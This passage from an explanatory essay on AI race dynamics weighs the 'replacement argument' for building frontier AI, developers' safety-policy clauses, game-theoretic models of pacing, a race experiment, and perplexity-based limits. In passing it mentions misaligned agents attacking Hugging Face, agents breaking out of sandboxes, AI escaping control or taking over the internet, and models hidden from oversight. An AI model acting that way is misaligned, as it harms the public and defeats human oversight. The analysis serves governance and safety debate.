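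Building first may also make the rival hurry. A rival that skips tests to catch up will build a more dangerous system, so the developer has to compare the rival's chance and risk in both cases:

| Case | Rival's chance of building | Risk of rival's system | Own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 80% | 10% | 0 | 8% |
| Build, with little displacement | 60% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Build, with large displacement | 20% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
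| Build, with moderate displacement | 35% | 10% | 4% | 7.5% |
| The same, but the rival hurries | 35% | 13% | 4% | 8.55% |

With moderate displacement, building passes the test, but only if the rival doesn't hurry.

### Making rivals safer

Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The race to the top is supposed to make rivals safer rather than stop them from building. In the example, if the rival still has an 80% chance of building, Anthropic's influence would have to cut the risk from the rival's system from 10% to below 5% to make up for the 4% risk from its own system.

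Amodei says that a leading company has more influence on others, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is leading others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so on his view the second race does not make up for the first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company could also set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

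The objection is strong because a company in second place would probably do less to speed up its rivals. Nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

### When both systems get built

A careful developer's launch often does little to stop rivals from building a similar system, because a successful product attracts competitors, who can see that the idea works and that customers will pay for it. The effect is even smaller when there are many rivals. If five rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building, the chance that at least one will is 83%. If the launch persuades one of them to give up, the chance falls only to 76%.

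Two developers can also each think the other is the careless one. Suppose each estimates its own system's risk at 4% and the other's at 10%, and expects that building will cut the other's chance of building by 60 percentage points. Building passes the test for both, so both build. If each system's actual risk is 7%, the public faces a total risk of about 14%, instead of the 7% from a single system.

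An outsider who examined both systems could correct such estimates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block those with unacceptable risks. A developer's opinion of its rivals would then matter much less.

### Less time for safeguards

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that it is in nobody's interest to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. They write mainly about states, but their argument about time also applies to companies. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability. In Carlsmith's terms, the capability frontier advances faster while the safety range has less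 time to catch up.

One reply is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower development would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many safeguards are social, and legislatures and diplomats can't work twice as fast just because models improve twice as fast.

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. But he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

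Being careful may also reduce only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by a system with the wrong goals, the misuse of an obedient system to seize power, and a war that one state starts to keep another from getting AGI. A developer that trains its models well makes a takeover less likely, but it may make war more likely if it also speeds up the race to AGI.

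If a careful developer's system does displace a less careful one's, the effect may also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. A developer that builds a system to get ahead of such a state could end up supplying the state with that system.

They are less sure about a rival that will race no matter what anyone else does, which is the case the replacement argument describes. They leave open whether racing would then be right, but they find it implausible that a rival would be certain to race, and they think an actor can influence whether its rivals do.

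### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

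Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, of dropping its commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24 and reported that the share sale had raised more than $81 billion.

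The charge about investors is most directly relevant to the replacement argument. If shareholders have paid for a lead in self-improving AI, Anthropic will find it harder to give up that lead when its safeguards fall behind. But the signatories don't estimate what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Some signatories want to halt AI development and others want to speed it up, so they probably wouldn't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

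Amodei published the second essay twelve days later. In it, he defends the company's general strategy, acknowledging many mistakes but arguing that its record supports the approach. He also rejects a halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In the essay, Anthropic's CEO also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced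 models.

These delays are evidence against the charge of recklessness. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". But the delays weaken Anthropic's case for dropping its commitment in February, because they show that the company can slow down alone. Six weeks is also far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

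### What developers' policies allow when rivals are less careful

Some developers have written a form of the replacement argument into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls it marginal risk analysis, or arguing that a system's risks are relatively low given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The version with this wording took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

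OpenAI has a narrower clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | The risk from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other systems | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards |
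| What the developer must show | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, and any benefits of continuing | That weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
| What it must tell the public | The analysis, with possible redactions, and what it has done to warn people and encourage regulation | That it has made the adjustment |
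| Other conditions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve if the comparison plays a major role | Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's |

Anthropic's conditions are stricter than OpenAI's about who decides, because its chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the trust. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, doesn't have to show that the decision leaves the overall risk unchanged. OpenAI also has to stay safer than its rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

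Anthropic's policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. It will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
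- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

In February, Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall rather than researchers' productivity.

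These promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, a close race with a careless competitor. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. If even one of those competitors is careless, the promise to match the others doesn't apply either. Anthropic does write that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover.

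Whether a rival's carelessness justifies weaker safeguards also depends on the type of harm. Refusing to help a criminal may prevent little if another company's model would give the same help. But if a developer's own agent might break out of its sandbox, a rival's equally dangerous agent adds a second threat without reducing the first. Clauses that let a developer weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weak are therefore easier to defend for misuse than for accidents or loss of control.

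### Options between building and forgoing

A developer often has other choices besides releasing a system in full and giving it up:

| Option | What the developer keeps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give access only to vetted customers | Some revenue, and evidence from real use | A customer misuses the system, or someone steals the weights |
| Build a slower or less autonomous system | Most of the benefit for work that isn't urgent | Customers who want full autonomy go to the rival |
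| Use it only inside the company | Its help with research, including safety research | It causes harm from inside, with less outside scrutiny |
| Delay it | The choice to build later | The rival gains ground |
| Build a system that isn't an agent | Predictions, explanations and advice | Somebody connects it to tools and turns it into an agent |

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed a design of the last kind, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain it is. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions.

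The maintenance firm could use such a system as an adviser, asking it which customer entries probably belong to the same person and having staff make the changes. It could also keep its agent and ask the adviser how likely each proposed merge is to cause harm. The gate would then block any merge whose probability of harm is above a set limit.

Scientist AI is a useful alternative if people mainly need answers. It is a weaker substitute when a system is valuable because it acts quickly and without supervision, as with 2,000 merges a day. To guard an agent, it would also have to understand the agent's actions well enough to predict their effects, and nobody has shown that it could do this for the most capable agents.

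Restrictions can change the result of the displacement test. In the failing case, building averted 2 points of risk and added 4. If vetted access and a speed limit cut the developer's own risk to 1% and displacement stays at 20 points, building passes. But if most customers reject the restricted system and displacement falls to 5 points, building averts only half a point and fails again.

### Applying the test to the maintenance agent

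The replacement argument hardly applies to the firm in the running example. If the firm decides not to let an agent edit its customer database, no rival will connect a more dangerous agent to that database instead. So the firm only has to decide whether the agent's benefits justify its risks. A competitor might run a careless agent on its own customers' records, but that doesn't make a mistake in the firm's records any less harmful.

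The argument becomes relevant if the firm starts selling the agent. Suppose 1,000 businesses might buy one. A rival's agent has a 10% chance each year of permanently destroying a customer's data, and the firm's has a 4% chance. If the firm stays out of the market, 800 businesses buy the rival's agent and about 80 of them lose data each year.

| | Businesses using the rival's agent | Businesses using the firm's agent | Expected losses |
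|---|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 800 | 0 | 80 |
| Most of its buyers would have used the rival's agent | 200 | 700 | 20 + 28 = 48 |
| Most of its buyers would have used no agent | 700 | 300 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| The same, but better backups cut its risk to 1% | 700 | 300 | 70 + 3 = 73 |

A firm selling a maintenance agent can displace a less careful rival's product more easily than a frontier model developer can, because a business that buys one maintenance agent seldom buys another. The firm can also measure this displacement by asking new customers what they would otherwise have used. Even so, better backups are the safer choice, because they reduce losses whatever the rival does.

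### Applying the test to a frontier model

Building a frontier model probably does very little to keep rivals from building one. If the leading companies are only months apart, rivals are likely to build a comparable model whether or not any one company does.

Suppose a rival has a 95% chance of building the system if the developer abstains and a 90% chance if the developer builds it. If the rival's system would carry a 10% risk, building lowers the risk from the rival from 9.5% to 9%, so it reduces the total only if the developer's own system adds less than 0.5 percentage points. If the developer's example and published safety research also cut the risk of the rival's system to 7%, the risk from the rival falls to 6.3%, and the developer's own system could add up to 3.2 points before building became the riskier choice.

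For a company such as Anthropic, the case for building therefore rests mostly on influence and the model's benefits, and very little on replacement. Amodei adds that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. These claims could be true, but they need their own evidence. To support them, a developer could publish which rivals have adopted its practices, how soon, and whether its releases led them to speed up. It would also have to show that it needed a frontier model to have this influence.

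### Why irreversible harm changes the answer

If the firm that sells maintenance agents has misjudged the risk, it can find out from its first 50 customers and withdraw the product. Some of those customers may lose data permanently, but the firm can compensate them and protect the rest. A developer whose model escapes its control, or whose published weights turn out to be dangerous, may be unable to correct the mistake.

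Suppose a developer thinks displacement is equally likely to be 20 points or 60. In the original example, the total risk would be 10% at 20 points and 6% at 60. Building immediately would therefore carry an average risk of 8%, the same as abstaining.

Now suppose the developer can wait and find out which is true, but the rival's head start adds half a percentage point of risk. The developer then builds only if displacement is large, so the average risk is (8 + 6)/2 + 0.5 = 7.5%, which makes waiting better than building or abstaining right away.

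If the developer can withdraw the system, it can do better still by building first and learning from use. Suppose it discovers a small displacement after incurring a tenth of its own 4% risk. It withdraws the system, and the rival's chance of building returns to 80%, for a total risk of 8.4%. The average is then (8.4 + 6)/2 = 7.2%. On the same estimates, it is therefore better to build a system that the developer can withdraw and delay one that it can't.

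Arrow and Fisher's natural area can still be developed later if it is preserved now. Similarly, a developer that waits can still build its system later, though perhaps from a weaker position. Waiting loses this advantage if a rival's lead could become permanent, which is what people who favour racing fear most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive, but they treat the question as open.

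Small risks of irreversible harm also accumulate, because a frontier developer faces the same decision with each new model. In the example where building passes comfortably, it cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 8% to 6%. Over ten such decisions with independent risks, building would be the better choice every time, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 46%, compared with 57% if the developer always abstained.

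## Shared rules that spread the cost of restraint

A developer that decides alone whether to hold back has to guess what its rivals will do. If a rule binds every developer, no rival is allowed to build the system first. The displacement test then gives less reason to build, and a developer that holds back no longer gives its rivals a lead.

### How a penalty changes the choice

Suppose two equally advanced developers each choose between racing and keeping to a safe pace. If neither races, each earns 10. If both race, each earns 12. If only one races, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. But if either races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both developers' earnings, which lowers their expected earnings by a fifth.

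| Developer A | Developer B | No rule | Penalty of 3 for racing | Penalty of 6 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pace | Safe pace | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Safe pace | Races | 4, 12 | 4, 9 | 4, 6 |
| Races | Safe pace | 12, 4 | 9, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Races | Races | 9.6, 9.6 | 6.6, 6.6 | 3.6, 3.6 |

Without a rule, A and B each do better by racing, whether or not the other races. So both race, and each expects 9.6 instead of the 10 they could expect if neither raced, while the public faces a 20% chance of catastrophe.

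With a penalty of 3, a developer that expects the other to comply will comply too, because racing alone earns 9. But a developer that expects the other to race will still race, since 6.6 is better than 4. A penalty of 6 makes complying the better choice in both cases, so the developers don't need to trust each other.

These figures hold only if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

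### When companies slow down without a regulator

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking companies would slow down without any outside penalty. In their model, two companies continuously choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced company. The safety threshold is the level that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

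Each company's profit at any moment is:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Since α is larger than β, a company gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains overall when both advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh examined a strategy in which the company that is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until the threshold or the rival catches up. Once both companies are level with the threshold, they advance at speed g, which the economists call pacing. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

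Whether this strategy is stable, meaning that neither company gains by abandoning it alone, depends on the disaster risk:

| Disaster risk per unit of time | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only permanent racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

(If the risk varies with the distance above the threshold, the model uses a single equivalent value.)

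The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that the companies get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the disaster risk is below this cutoff, the companies profit more by racing. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.3 leads to racing. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same risk of 0.3 rules out permanent racing.

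Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows down gets permanent, safe pacing if its rival slows down too. If the rival races regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

A shared rule could therefore need little enforcement in the middle range, where each company mainly needs assurance that the other will comply. Below the lower cutoff, each company would profit by breaking a voluntary agreement, so the rule needs a real penalty.

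### Hidden models

Companies often use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of (1 − g) × delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the company gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react.

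In the middle range, pacing now survives only if the delay in detecting cheating is short enough. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time. At a risk of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. Companies in less danger have less to lose by cheating, so they must be able to detect it much sooner.

The model leaves out things that matter in practice. It has only two companies, and both know the risk exactly. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one that thinks it is small will race. The model also omits public losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took those losses into account. As things stand, companies may race even when the public would much prefer them to slow down.

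The assumption that safety research moves at a fixed speed is also doubtful. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with broader AI progress. If slower development also slows safety research, companies gain less from pacing than the model implies.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not choose the strategies that the model predicts. To see how they behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development:

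| Own choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But each Unsafe choice raised a winner's chance of suffering a setback and losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% chance of losing everything.

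The main analysis covered 338 participants. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk, which they measured in a separate task, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the rest of the text support this one.)

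The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Participants who had just chosen Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In one analysis, when both participants had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which was barely statistically significant. A similar analysis found an increase of about a quarter, which wasn't significant. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship slightly reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

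The experiment gives some reason to expect rivals to copy each other's carelessness, but it can't show how strongly laboratories or states would do so. The participants played a short game against a single rival whose every move they could see. A setback hurt only the person who took the risk, while a disaster from a frontier model would hurt other people too. Laboratories answer to boards, investors and regulators, and states also have military reasons to race. The participants couldn't make or enforce agreements, so the experiment didn't test whether a shared rule would help.

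### The 2026 proposals

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing AI development, meaning slowing it enough for safety work to keep up. The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its commitments and examine its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
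- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also pace frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

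Pachocki also called for shared rules in September. He proposed turning the companies' own safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would evolve and could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities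 grow.

Under this proposal, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, given how much harder Astra was to monitor than its predecessor. But developers would have to agree on the tests in advance. Otherwise, each could choose the ones its model passes.

### Perplexity as a measure

To track how capable models are becoming, OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before:

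log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2.8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

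Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores on November 22. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives these values, to which the last column adds the corresponding perplexity:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
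| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

A shared perplexity limit might, for example, forbid developers to go below 0.70 until they pass a safety test. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would also cover gains from better algorithms. If a new method halved the computing power a model needs, a developer could build a stronger model without exceeding the computing limit, but the perplexity limit would still apply at the same point.

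Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) supports publishing the scores. One problem it raises is that perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and greatly improved its models in between by training them to reason. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that progress, so an agreement would need a second measure for later training.

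Developers' scores also aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could correct for this by dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to use the same test text. Rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's private source code, and if OpenAI published it, rivals could train on it. A neutral auditor could keep a secret collection of text and test every model on it.

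The philosopher Toby Ord has also asked whether a flaw in the measurement explains the shape of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He suggests first comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones. That could show that a company is speeding up, but not whether two companies had reached the same limit.

### What critics say

According to Constantin, OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, like OpenAI's post, concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, since a developer could accept both principles without changing anything.

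The proposal still has some value as a first step. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to limit in many possible pacing agreements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) acknowledges that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage to start the discussion.

Another objection is that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A limit could protect a leader's position, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader has to let its rival catch up.

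Karpf's shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to relying on Anthropic's voluntary commitment. It applies less to the legislation Amodei proposed two months later, if the law includes penalties.

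### What an agreement would need

The trigger has to work before a model becomes dangerous. Perplexity is useful because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining and stop as the model approaches the limit. But it can't show when it is safe to continue, so the agreement also needs a test of the safeguards.

That test has to be hard to pass by luck. If inadequate safeguards have a 5% chance of passing one version of the test, a developer that takes ten independent versions has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agreement should therefore limit retakes or count every result. An auditor should also choose the test cases, so that the developer can't train its monitors to catch only those.

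Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating without revealing trade secrets or security flaws. An auditor could run the tests on the developer's own machines and publish only whether the model passed. The developer could also publish a hash of its training records so that an auditor could detect any later changes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators because they could report hidden progress sooner. The agreement would have to guarantee the evaluators' access, because OpenAI was able to exclude important questions from METR's investigation.

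More openness could also encourage violations. In the race experiment, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after seeing a rival do so. So if inspectors report a violation and nobody punishes it, others may commit violations too.

Somebody must be able to order a pause. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities:

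- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

Of these proposals, only Amodei's from June would give a public authority clear power over a developer that refuses to comply. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) says it would let the government block dangerous models and also reverse a deployment. These powers would cover only risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. A power over deployment wouldn't stop a dangerous model during training, so a pacing law would have to cover training too.

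The choice between these versions also affects the antitrust problem. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay better models can look like one. Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could use the same meetings to protect their prices or keep out newcomers. A law that sets the limits would avoid much of this problem, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. Until then, each company can publish perplexity scores and admit evaluators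 without agreeing with its rivals on when to release anything.

### Developers outside the agreement

A national rule gains only limited time if foreign developers keep racing. If a foreign developer is six months behind and the rule holds domestic developers to half speed, the foreign developer catches up in a year. If export controls on chips hold it to three-quarters of full speed, it catches up in two years. After that, the foreign developer has the most advanced systems, and the domestic rule no longer limits the risk.

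Amodei therefore wants to combine export controls with negotiations. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't let either country verify that the other has slowed down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

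Models with published weights are easier to measure because anyone can download one and calculate its perplexity. But nobody can recall published weights, so the agreement would have to bind whoever trains the original model and require the safety test before publication.
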